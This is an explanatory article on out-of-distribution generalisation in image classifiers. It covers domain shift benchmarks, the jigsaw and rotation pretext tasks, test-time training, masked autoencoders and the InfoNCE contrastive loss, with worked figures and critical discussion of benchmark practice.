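# Self-supervised pretext tasks and contrastive learning for out-of-distribution generalisation, and what they cost

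## What do domain shift, pretext task and contrastive learning mean?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its labelled training data. Most models lose accuracy on such data, sometimes a lot. One proposed remedy is to train the network, partly or wholly, on tasks that need no human labels.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measures this loss in tumour detection, using 455,954 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled as tumour or no tumour. A network trained on patches from some of the hospitals was right on 93.2% of fresh patches from those hospitals, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital left out of training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy at the new hospital varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation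 of 6.4 points). The two figures also come from different patches, so part of the gap may arise only because the new hospital's slides are harder. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that slides from different hospitals differ mainly in staining, because laboratories colour their tissue differently.

Each hospital here is a domain, meaning a source or style of data with its own distribution. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, so two hospitals can differ in how their slides look, how many of their patients have cancer, or both. Domain shift is the difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on.

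Koh and colleagues trained their network by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary supervised training. It pools the labelled examples from all training domains and minimises the average error, regardless of which domain each example came from. ERM is the standard baseline in this field. Its weakness is that the network can rely on any cue that lowers the training error. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones, the shade of the stain predicts the diagnosis in the training data but not elsewhere, which makes it a spurious correlation.

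Pathology models have grown since 2020, but they still pick up differences between hospitals. Most now build on a large encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten publicly available models of this kind and found that all of them strongly encode the medical centre. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 on slides from the same Camelyon collection. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the features with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 0.91 to 1.00, and could separate tumour from normal tissue with 0.93 to 0.99. The features contain both kinds of information, and problems start when the hospital affects them more than the biology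 does.

OOD detection is a different problem from generalisation, because a detector only has to flag an unfamiliar slide, not classify it correctly.

### Domain generalisation and domain adaptation

If the new hospital sends a batch of slides in advance, without diagnoses, a developer can use them in training, for instance to measure how the new stain differs from the old ones and correct for it. This setting is called domain adaptation. If the hospital sends nothing, the setting is domain generalisation, where training uses no data from the target domain, labelled or unlabelled. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction.

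Domain generalisation is the harder setting, but sometimes the only realistic one. Zhou and colleagues recount that the problem was first posed for software that sorts the cells in a patient's blood sample. Samples differ between patients, and nobody can collect data from every future patient before training. The algorithm has to find what stays constant across the training domains and rely on it staying constant in new ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that every method in this setting relies on some assumption of this kind, which the training data cannot test.

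The boundary between domain generalisation and domain adaptation matters more than usual for self-supervised methods, because they need no labels and can therefore train on unannotated target images. An experiment that tests on sketches measures domain generalisation if it runs a label-free task only on photos, paintings and cartoons. If the same experiment also runs the task on the unlabelled test sketches, it measures domain adaptation, and a gain is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a domain that nobody has sampled.

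Target data can also leak in less openly. An encoder trained on images from across the web has probably already been trained on sketches, so a later test on sketches doesn't really test it on an unseen domain, a problem called domain contamination. Choosing a model's settings by their accuracy on the test domain also leaks target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as valid benchmarking.

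### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on targets that a program computes from the data itself. A pretext task is a self-supervised task that matters only for the features it teaches. Cut an image into tiles, shuffle them, and ask the network for the original order: nobody needs the answer, but finding it requires some grasp of how the parts of an object fit together. Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, sort these tasks into four families:

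- masked prediction, which hides part of the input and asks for the missing piece;
- transformation prediction, which alters the input and asks what the alteration was (shuffled tiles and rotated images belong here);
- instance discrimination, which asks whether two inputs derive from the same original;
- clustering, which groups similar inputs and uses the groups as labels.

Contrastive learning is a popular form of instance discrimination. It usually starts from augmentations, which are random alterations, such as a crop or a change of colour, that should leave an image's meaning intact. Two altered copies of one image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form a negative pair. The contrastive objective trains the encoder to produce similar features for positive pairs and dissimilar features for negative pairs. An encoder that has to match a patch with its recoloured copy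 makes little use of colour, which would help if two hospitals differ in stain but hurt if two diagnoses differ in colour.

A self-supervised task can be used at three points in training. One is alongside the labelled task, as an extra loss. The two tasks share one encoder, each has its own small output module, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

The pretext task can also come before the labelled task, as pre-training. The developer first trains the encoder and an output module for the pretext task on a large unlabelled collection, then keeps the encoder and replaces the output module with a new one for the task of interest. Comparisons need some care because the usual baseline has been pre-trained too. On its photographic and drawn datasets, the ERM baseline of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz starts from a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) already trained on ImageNet, a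 collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In practice, the choice is therefore usually whether to pre-train with or without labels, and on which images.

The last possibility is to update the model at test time. The deployed model receives an unlabelled image and adjusts its weights slightly by solving the pretext task on that image before predicting its label. According to Zhou and colleagues, the target data available to such methods is a single example or a small batch. Test-time training therefore falls between the two settings above, because the model sees no target data in its original training but adapts to some in use.

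There are two common ways to build a classifier on a pre-trained encoder. A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on top. Fine-tuning trains the whole network on the labelled task, starting from the pre-trained weights. Ericsson and colleagues note that probing suits cases with very few labels and makes methods easier to compare, since there is less to tune. Fine-tuning becomes more reliable as labelled data grow, and it is more likely to help when the new data or task differ a lot from those used in pre-training. Their survey found mixed results on which is more accurate.

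A probe result mainly reflects the features, while a fine-tuned result also reflects how labelled training changed them. Probes can also be used to test whether the features contain information a developer would rather they didn't. The hospital test that Grisi and colleagues ran is similar to a linear probe in that it keeps the encoder frozen, but it classifies each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours.

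### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on domain generalisation comes from four image collections. Researchers usually train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, repeat this for each domain and average the results.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | four photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, PASCAL VOC 2007) | 5 | 10,729 |
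| Office-Home | art, clip art, product, real-world | 65 | 15,588 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 |

VLCS contains only photographs, and its domains differ in how the photographs were collected. Li and colleagues built PACS because they thought such photo-only tests were too easy: a plain network fine-tuned on all the training domains did about as well as the specialised methods. They also wanted to include a domain where images are scarce, such as sketches. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which covers everyday objects, and *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet. Both datasets began as tests of domain adaptation, but researchers now also use them for domain generalisation, so a score on either means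 little unless the reader knows which rules applied. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed software runs all four datasets under common conditions, along with a set of wildlife photographs and two sets of altered handwritten digits.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that these are the right datasets, since anyone who needs to classify cartoons could collect and label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. WILDS, the source of the hospital case above, comes closer to that. Its ten datasets include photographs from wildlife cameras, satellite images, molecules, product reviews and computer code, with real differences between, for example, cameras, countries or users. Some of them test on domains absent from training. Others test subpopulation shift, where every test domain appears in training but in different proportions, and the score is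 typically the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which a standard model lost substantial accuracy, so WILDS is useful for testing remedies but a poor guide to how common such losses are.

A further group of tests takes models that classify ImageNet photographs and gives them other pictures of the same kinds of object.

- **ImageNetV2**, from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), is a new test set whose makers followed the original collection process as closely as they could. It has the mildest shift of the five.
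- **ImageNet-Sketch**, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- **ImageNet-R**, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 classes.
- **ImageNet-A**, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), has 7,500 unaltered images that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.
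- **ObjectNet**, from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, lists 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's.

### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on shifted ones too, which makes raw OOD accuracy hard to interpret. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

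Their solution is to ask how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution (ID) accuracy would predict. They call this quantity effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here f is the model, acc_ID is its accuracy on the standard test and acc_OOD is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the OOD accuracy to expect at a given ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues obtained β by fitting a line to the ID and OOD accuracies of 78 models trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. They fitted it on logit-scaled axes, which replace an accuracy p with log(p/(1−p)) and so stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Where the shifted test covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured standard accuracy on those same classes.

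*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions, loses about 6. An ordinary model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore reach about 63% on ImageNetV2, so β(0.75) = 0.63. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would reach 69%, so its effective robustness is 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06, or six percentage points. An ordinary model could also reach 69% on ImageNetV2 by becoming more accurate on ImageNet, but it would still lie on the line, with an effective robustness of zero.

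The measure is reliable only when the line fits the data well. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2, but the trend for ImageNet-A bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, the network used to select its images. Fang and colleagues therefore leave ImageNet-A out of some of their comparisons.

A training method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so a model with a high ρ can still be bad. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of a model trained with the method minus that of the same model trained without it. For example, on a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained on deliberately perturbed images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ResNet-50s trained without those images.

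## How do jigsaw and rotation puzzles help a network in a domain it has not seen?

In *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues (2019) introduced JiGen, a method that trains one network both to name the objects in pictures and to work out how the tiles of those same pictures have been shuffled. The idea is that the layout of an object's parts changes less between domains than its colours and textures do. A giraffe's head sits on top of its neck in both a photograph and a pencil sketch, so a network that has to learn where parts belong may pick up features that work for both.

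Jigsaw puzzles were already a common pretext task, but recent solvers needed a special architecture that passed each tile through its own copy of the network and combined the results only near the end. JiGen joins the shuffled tiles into one image of the original size, so any standard image network can both classify the image and solve the puzzle.

### JiGen step by step

1. A program cuts each training image into a 3 by 3 grid of nine tiles.
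2. It rearranges the tiles according to one of 30 fixed orderings. Nine tiles allow 9! = 362,880 orderings, so the developers pick 30 in advance by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two orderings differ. Orderings that differ in many positions are easier to tell apart than orderings that differ by one swap, which might only exchange two tiles of blank sky.
3. Ordered and shuffled images go through the same encoder.
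4. Two output layers, or heads, use the encoder's features. The object head names the object, and the jigsaw head gives the number of the ordering.
5. The errors of both heads adjust the encoder.

In symbols, the joint loss is

L = Σ ℓ(c(f(x)), y) + α Σ ℓ(q(f(z)), p)

Here f is the encoder, c the object head and q the jigsaw head. In the first sum, x is an image in its original order and y is its label. In the second, z is an image used for the puzzle and p is the index of its ordering. The cross-entropy loss ℓ is small when a head gives a high probability to the right answer. The weight α sets how much the puzzle loss counts.

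Another setting, β, is the share of images in each batch that are left unshuffled (it is unrelated to the function β in effective robustness). JiGen trains on batches of 128 images, so at β = 0.6 about 77 are intact and 51 are shuffled. Carlucci and colleagues chose α and β by cross-validation on a tenth of the images from the training domains, without using the test domain.

Intact images count towards both the object-recognition loss and the jigsaw loss, because the correct order is one of the 30 possible answers. Shuffled images count only towards the jigsaw loss. Carlucci and colleagues leave them out of the recognition loss because scrambled pictures would make objects harder to recognise. Including them would probably also undermine the puzzle's purpose of teaching layout, since a network that must recognise a dog from nine scattered tiles learns to do so without the layout.

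The jigsaw head is not needed after training, so a prediction takes no more computation than with an ordinary classifier, but the extra loss adds computation during training.

### What the puzzle adds

The main test was PACS. The baseline was ERM with the same network, and in both cases the encoder started from weights learned on ImageNet's labelled photographs. These are the accuracies with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, averaged over three runs:

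| Domain left out of training | ERM baseline (%) | JiGen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 77.85 | 79.42 |
| Cartoon | 74.86 | 75.25 |
| Sketch | 67.74 | 71.35 |
| Photo | 95.73 | 96.03 |
| Average | 79.05 | 80.51 |

More than half of the average gain comes from sketches, the domain that looks least like the photographs the encoder was first trained on. With AlexNet, an older and weaker network, average accuracy rose from 71.52% to 73.38%, with a five-point gain on sketches and a one-point loss on photos. The gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller, at 0.5 points on VLCS, which contains only photos, and 0.7 on Office-Home.

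In 2019, JiGen was already less accurate on PACS than D-SAM, a rival that adds separate modules for each training domain and averaged 80.72% with ResNet-18. D-SAM scored higher than JiGen on sketches (77.83%) but lower on the other three domains. The two papers used different baselines, over which D-SAM gained 1.2 points and JiGen 1.5. Carlucci and colleagues tabulate AlexNet results from five papers, whose ERM scores range from 65.27% to 71.52% even though the method is nominally the same. A gain of one or two points may therefore disappear when the baseline is carefully tuned.

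Carlucci and colleagues also tried the older approach of using the puzzle for pre-training. They fine-tuned a network on the PACS training domains after it had learned to solve jigsaws on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. It averaged 59.41%, and an improved version reached 59.57%, about 12 points below the ordinary AlexNet baseline. This shows that the puzzle can't replace labels, but it is weaker evidence about the joint loss, because the jigsaw network also had a different, nine-branch architecture. A cleaner test pre-trained the nine-branch network with labels, then compared PACS training with and without the jigsaw loss. Accuracy was 64.89% with the loss and 62.66% without it.

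*Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (Bucci, D'Innocente and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, also kept the architecture the same. After fine-tuning, a plain AlexNet pre-trained on whole-image jigsaws alone reached 51.48% on PACS, one pre-trained on rotations alone reached 60.19%, and one pre-trained with ImageNet's labels reached 71.81%. For these early pretext tasks, at least, adding the puzzle to labelled training worked much better than replacing the labels with it.

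Accuracy is much higher under domain adaptation, where the network also trains on the unlabelled test images. In this setting, JiGen reached between 85.74% and 86.46% on PACS with ResNet-18, depending on how heavily it weighted the puzzle on those images. This version also had a loss that pushes the object head towards confident predictions on the test images, so the improvement can't be credited to the puzzle alone.

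### Rotation as the puzzle

Bucci and colleagues also tried a simpler task for the extra loss, in which a head predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. When they combined the rotation and jigsaw tasks, they gave each its own head. The table gives average accuracy over the left-out domains.

| Benchmark and network | ERM baseline (%) | Jigsaw (%) | Rotation (%) | Both (%) |
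|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.81 | 73.05 | 73.30 | 74.08 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.40 | 79.80 | 81.87 | 81.41 |
| VLCS, AlexNet | 72.49 | 73.33 | 73.88 | 73.15 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 60.51 | 61.20 | 63.53 | 64.06 |

Rotation did at least as well as the jigsaw in every case. Using both tasks helped in two cases and was slightly worse than rotation alone in the other two. Most of rotation's gain on PACS with ResNet-18 again came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 65.81% to 76.17%. Rotation made no difference on cartoons.

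The sketch result is surprising because Carlucci and colleagues tried rotation in 2019 and gained only 0.6 points on PACS with AlexNet. They suggested that orientation is less informative for cartoons and sketches, which often show objects at odd angles. The later experiments used values of α and β chosen separately for rotation, which may explain the difference. If so, these methods depend on their settings more than the papers' own tests suggest.

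Bucci and colleagues changed one setting at a time on PACS with AlexNet, and the results are fairly reassuring. Changing the number of orderings from 5 to 1,000 moved average accuracy by only 1.5 points, and nearly all the results stayed above the baseline. Grids from 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 all beat it too. The batch ratio, β, matters more. At β = 0 nearly every image is shuffled, so the object head rarely gets an intact image and accuracy stays below 20% on a seven-class test. At β = 1 nothing is shuffled and the puzzle always has the same answer. The network then matches the baseline if α is small, but may start to memorise if α is near 1.

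To match a rival's protocol, Bucci and colleagues reported the highest test accuracy that each model reached at any point in training. This is a form of oracle selection, because it uses the test domain to choose the model. For the jigsaw on PACS with AlexNet, it raised accuracy from 73.05% to 74.86%. That gain of 1.8 points is larger than the 1.2 points the jigsaw itself had added.

DDAIG, the most accurate competing method in the ResNet-18 comparison on PACS, scored 83.10%. It needs to know which domain each training image comes from, and its developers chose its settings separately for each test domain. The puzzles need no domain labels, which helps when data come from many undocumented sources.

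One experiment tested the puzzles in a setting between domain generalisation and domain adaptation. The network sorted photographs of cars into four body types, and each of the 30 combinations of viewing angle and model year was a domain. It had labels for one domain and unlabelled pictures from 28 others, but no pictures from the test domain. Training on the labelled domain alone gave an average accuracy of 56.80% over the 870 pairings of labelled and test domains. Adding the jigsaw loss raised this to 63.00%, and adding the rotation loss instead raised it to 61.77%. A specialised method that was also given the angle and year of the test domain reached 65.10%. The puzzles helped much more here than on PACS, probably because they could use the pictures from the 28 unlabelled domains, which ordinary training could not.

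### Shape, regularisation and texture

Carlucci and colleagues attribute the gains to shape and part layout. As evidence, they show activation maps, which mark the image regions that contribute most to the predicted class. JiGen's maps cover the object more accurately than the baseline's. In the failure cases, the maps still fall on the object, but the network predicts the wrong class.

The maps are weak evidence that better localisation caused the gains, though. Bucci and colleagues found that rotation's maps were less precise than the jigsaw's, especially on sketches. Yet with ResNet-18, rotation was almost eight points more accurate than the jigsaw on sketches.

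Another explanation is regularisation. An encoder that must serve two tasks has less freedom to fit accidental patterns in the labelled data, whatever the extra task teaches. The ablations fit this explanation at least as well as the other. A five-way puzzle helped about as much as a much harder one with 1,000 answers, and a four-way rotation task helped more than a 30-way jigsaw. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, also found that adding a rotation loss helps on ordinary test data. It lowered the error from 8.9% to 8.1% on unshifted CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These results don't cleanly separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

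In *Towards Shape Biased Unsupervised Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) argued that jigsaws don't teach shape reliably, because a network can also match neighbouring tiles by their texture. They repainted the tiles in different artistic styles so that matching textures no longer helps. On PACS with ResNet-18, this reached 84.46% accuracy, compared with 80.51% for JiGen.

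The improvement doesn't prove the argument, because the styles came from an outside collection of artworks in many media, which may resemble the paintings and sketches that PACS holds out for testing. Bucci and colleagues left a similar style-transfer method out of their comparison because it used extra image collections that its rivals did not. Applying the same artworks' styles to whole images, without any puzzle, would show how much the puzzle contributes.

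Rotation has a different weakness, because predicting a picture's angle requires the encoder to keep information about orientation in its features. This helps if dogs stand upright in every domain, but it can harm performance if the new domain shows objects at other angles. Tissue slides and satellite images have no natural top, so the network can only memorise the answers. The benchmarks above hardly test this, because their domains differ mainly in style, place and image quality.

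In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) looked for ImageNet classes that a classifier recognises about equally well upright and sideways. These are mostly things that people photograph from above. On the five classes they picked, updating a network with the rotation task made it classify fewer images correctly.

### Training on the test image itself

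Unlike JiGen, which stops learning when training ends, test-time training continues to update the network after deployment. Sun and colleagues, who proposed it, use rotation as the pretext task.

1. Before deployment, train an encoder with an object head and a rotation head on labelled data, adding the two losses together.
2. When a test image arrives, make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of it, and rotate them by known angles.
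3. Take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, changing only the encoder.
4. Name the object with the updated encoder and the unchanged object head.
5. Throw the update away, and start from the original weights for the next image.

An online version keeps each update and takes a single step per image, so the network gradually adapts to a stream of test data. It assumes that successive images come from the same domain or one that changes slowly. A stream that jumps between hospitals would break this assumption.

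Sun and colleagues tested the standard and online versions of their method on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, copies of the usual test sets with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. They compared both versions with plain training and with joint training, which uses the rotation loss but doesn't update the network after training. The standard version had higher average accuracy than joint training on every corruption and severity of CIFAR-10-C. The online version often beat joint training there by more than ten points, and was never worse by more than 0.2. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the online version more than tripled the accuracy on many corruptions, and on undamaged images it lost only 0.1 points against the baseline.

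On 13 of the 15 corruptions, the online version had lower error than a domain-adaptation method that also used rotation but trained on the whole unlabelled test set in advance. Sun and colleagues suggest that a network prepared in advance has to work for both the old and the new domain, whereas one updated online can forget the old.

Gains on more natural shifts were much smaller. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set built to match CIFAR-10, but classifiers make about twice as many errors on it. Error on this set was 17.4% with plain training, 16.7% with joint training and 15.9% with test-time training. On still frames from videos, an ImageNet model's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.5% with joint training, 63.8% with standard test-time training and 64.3% with the online version. Most of the improvement from test-time training is therefore on synthetic corruptions, whereas domain generalisation is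 mostly about shifts such as those between hospitals or between photographs and sketches.

### When an update helps

Solving a rotation task on an image lowers the rotation loss, but nothing guarantees that it also improves the object prediction. Sun and colleagues give a condition under which it does. Write l_m for the loss on the main task and l_s for the loss on the pretext task. The condition is that their gradients with respect to the shared weights θ point in broadly the same direction:

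⟨∇l_m(θ), ∇l_s(θ)⟩ > ε, for some ε > 0

The proof assumes that l_m is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most b times as fast as the weights, and that neither gradient is longer than G. A step of size η along the pretext gradient then changes the main loss by at most

−η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩ + (b/2)η²G²

The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that also lowers the main loss, and the second is the most that overshooting can add to that loss. With η = ε/(bG²), the sum is at most −ε²/(2bG²), so one step is certain to lower the main loss.

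Real networks aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Sun and colleagues therefore measured the gradient alignment on 75 test sets, one for each combination of corruption and severity. Its correlation with the improvement from test-time training was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version, which is strong support for the theory. However, the condition is of little help in deciding whether to turn updates on, because computing ∇l_m requires the test image's label. Gandelsman and colleagues make a similar criticism, saying that the theory replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, a pretext task whose gradients happen to align.

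They offer an explanation based on the trade-off between bias and variance. A fixed model is biased towards its training data, while a model trained only on the single test image would vary wildly from image to image. A few gradient steps from the trained weights fall somewhere between. They prove a version of this for a linear model, with Σ the covariance of the training inputs and x̃ the corrupted test input. The model finds the main direction of variation in

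M = (1 − λ)Σ + λx̃x̃ᵀ

and predicts from that direction. Setting λ = 0 gives the fixed model, and the theorem states that some λ above zero has a lower expected error. It assumes, among other things, that the label depends only on the main direction of the clean data, and that the corruption is an orthogonal transformation (one that preserves lengths and angles). The result explains why a little adaptation can help, but doesn't tell a developer how much to use.

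### Failures and the price of a prediction

The reported failures mostly involve a pretext task that is too easy or has no good answer. Sun and colleagues gave separate results for seven kinds of object in video frames. Compared with joint training, test-time training raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but did not improve it on aeroplanes. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation without the aeroplane itself. Even a person often can't tell which way up an aeroplane should be against an empty sky.

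*TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) showed that test-time training can lower accuracy when the new domain is very different from the old one. It proposes storing a summary of the training features before deployment and aligning the test features with it.

Then there is the cost. According to Sun and colleagues, the method is slower than ordinary prediction by a factor of

2 × batch size × number of gradient steps

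The 2 presumably stands for the forward and backward passes that each step needs. With a batch of 32 copies, for example, ten steps would multiply the computation for a prediction by 640, and the online version's single step would multiply it by 64. Handling the copies in parallel on a graphics processor makes the delay grow less than the computation, but it doesn't reduce the computation itself.

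Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to save computation, but they tested neither thoroughly. One is to skip images whose rotation loss is already low. About 80% of test images fell below their threshold, and the remaining 20% included most of the images the network got wrong. The other is to take one larger step instead of ten small ones, which gave almost the same accuracy in early experiments.

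### From rotation to masked images

Gandelsman and colleagues kept the framework but replaced the rotation puzzle with a masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. Unlike rotation, this task makes sense for images with no obvious upright orientation, such as an aeroplane in the sky or a lizard seen from above. Reconstruction updates helped on the five classes where rotation updates did harm.

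Gandelsman and colleagues also had to change how they trained the network. They started from a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and had already learned to reconstruct ImageNet pictures. They froze this encoder and trained only an object head on top of it, because fine-tuning the encoder on the labels as well worked badly with test-time training. Fine-tuning specialises the encoder in recognition, and the test-time updates then pull it back towards reconstruction and destroy features that the object head relies on.

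On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, 20 update steps per image raised accuracy on all 15 corruptions, from 32.1% to 43.3% on average. The best fixed alternative, a fine-tuned model without any updates, averaged 34.4%, about nine points below the updated model. Accuracy rose from 18.4% to 36.9% on glass blur, but only from 68.3% to 69.1% on changes in brightness. With the same settings, it rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on the real photographs of ImageNet-A and from 31.3% to 38.9% on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, so the benefit isn't limited to synthetic corruptions. The gains were smaller for a shift over time, between 0.2 and 1.2 points when training on older American yearbook portraits and testing on the most recent ones.

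Computation per prediction also increased. Each of the 20 steps uses 128 differently masked copies of the image, so Sun and colleagues' formula gives a factor of 5,120. The true factor is probably lower, because the encoder processes only the visible quarter of the patches. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than a fixed model, and did not try to make it fast.

Simpler ways of adapting at test time have become strong competitors. *Tent* (2020) has no pretext task and updates the model so that its predictions on test data become more confident. Pseudo-labelling trains the model on its own predictions as if they were labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2022) found methods of this kind more accurate than test-time training based on a pretext task. They also work on a model that someone else has already trained, whereas the method of Sun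 and colleagues needs a rotation head from the start.

Researchers continue to use pretext tasks at test time, especially on video, where neighbouring frames give the network more to learn from. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) starts from the masked-autoencoder version and changes the task from reconstructing the current frame to predicting the next one. *Family Matters* (2025) compares hiding regions of an image with hiding some of its spatial frequencies, for models that adapt continually. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) applies the original design, with a shared encoder, a main head and a self-supervised head, to patients from several hospitals.

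Rotation and jigsaw puzzles no longer seem to be among the leading methods, at least for test-time adaptation. *MoETTA* (2025), which adapts models to data streams that mix several kinds of shift, compares itself on ImageNet-C with seven methods it describes as state of the art. These include *Tent* but not the original test-time training or any other puzzle-based method.

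## How does a contrastive objective work, and how is it adapted to several domains?

Rotation and jigsaw tasks train an encoder to detect how an image has been altered, whereas a contrastive objective trains it to ignore the alteration by matching two altered copies, or views, of the same image. The augmentations determine which changes the encoder learns to ignore, and the other images in the comparison determine which cues help it match the views. Both choices can cause problems when the images come from several domains.

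### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive methods use a loss called InfoNCE or a close variant, NT-Xent (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy). For one view of an image i, the loss is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_i⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z_i, z_i⁺)/τ) + Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ) ]

- z_i is the feature vector of this view, called the anchor.
- z_i⁺ is the feature vector of the positive, the other view of the same image.
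- z_k is the feature vector of a negative, a view of a different image. The sum runs over all negatives.
- sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.
- τ is the temperature, a positive number that the developer chooses.

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right match, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training minimises the average loss over all anchors. Papers differ slightly in which terms they put in the denominator, so their loss values aren't directly comparable.

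Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, and three negatives have similarities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Candidate | Similarity | exp(sim/τ) at τ = 0.1 | exp(sim/τ) at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 2,981.0 | 4.95 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 148.4 | 2.72 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 7.4 | 1.49 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.22 |
| Sum | | 3,139.5 | 10.38 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the right match has a probability of 2,981.0/3,139.5, or 0.95, and the loss is about 0.05. At 0.5, the same features give a probability of 0.48 and a loss of about 0.74. An encoder that couldn't tell the four candidates apart would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39, at either temperature.

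The temperature also affects how much each negative matters. The loss pushes a negative away from the anchor with a force proportional to that negative's entry in the table. At a temperature of 0.1, the hardest negative (the one most similar to the anchor) accounts for 148.4 of the negatives' total of 158.5, or about 94%. At 0.5, it accounts for about 50%.

Concentrating on hard negatives is useful if they belong to a different class from the anchor. But the image most similar to a photograph of a giraffe may well be another giraffe, and the loss pushes that one away hardest. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) builds on earlier theory to analyse these class collisions. Its bound on the error of a later classifier includes a penalty for how widely each class is spread. With k negatives and a much larger number of equally common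 classes, C, the penalty's weight is about k/C. Collisions are therefore a bigger problem on a benchmark like PACS, where on average at least one random negative in seven shares the anchor's class, than on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### SimCLR, MoCo and their relatives

SimCLR, from 2020, is the simplest widely used version.

1. Take a batch of N images and make two random views of each by cropping, mirroring, blurring and changing the colours.
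2. Pass all 2N views through the encoder, then through a small extra network called the projection head.
3. Compute the loss with each view as the anchor, which has one positive and 2N − 2 negatives.
4. After training, discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without the colour changes the encoder could match them by colour alone. The projection head usually improves the features, but Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, left it out of their experiments on coloured digits because it lowered accuracy on both familiar and new colours. They suspect that the head, rather than the encoder, learned to ignore the domain, so this ability was lost when the head was removed.

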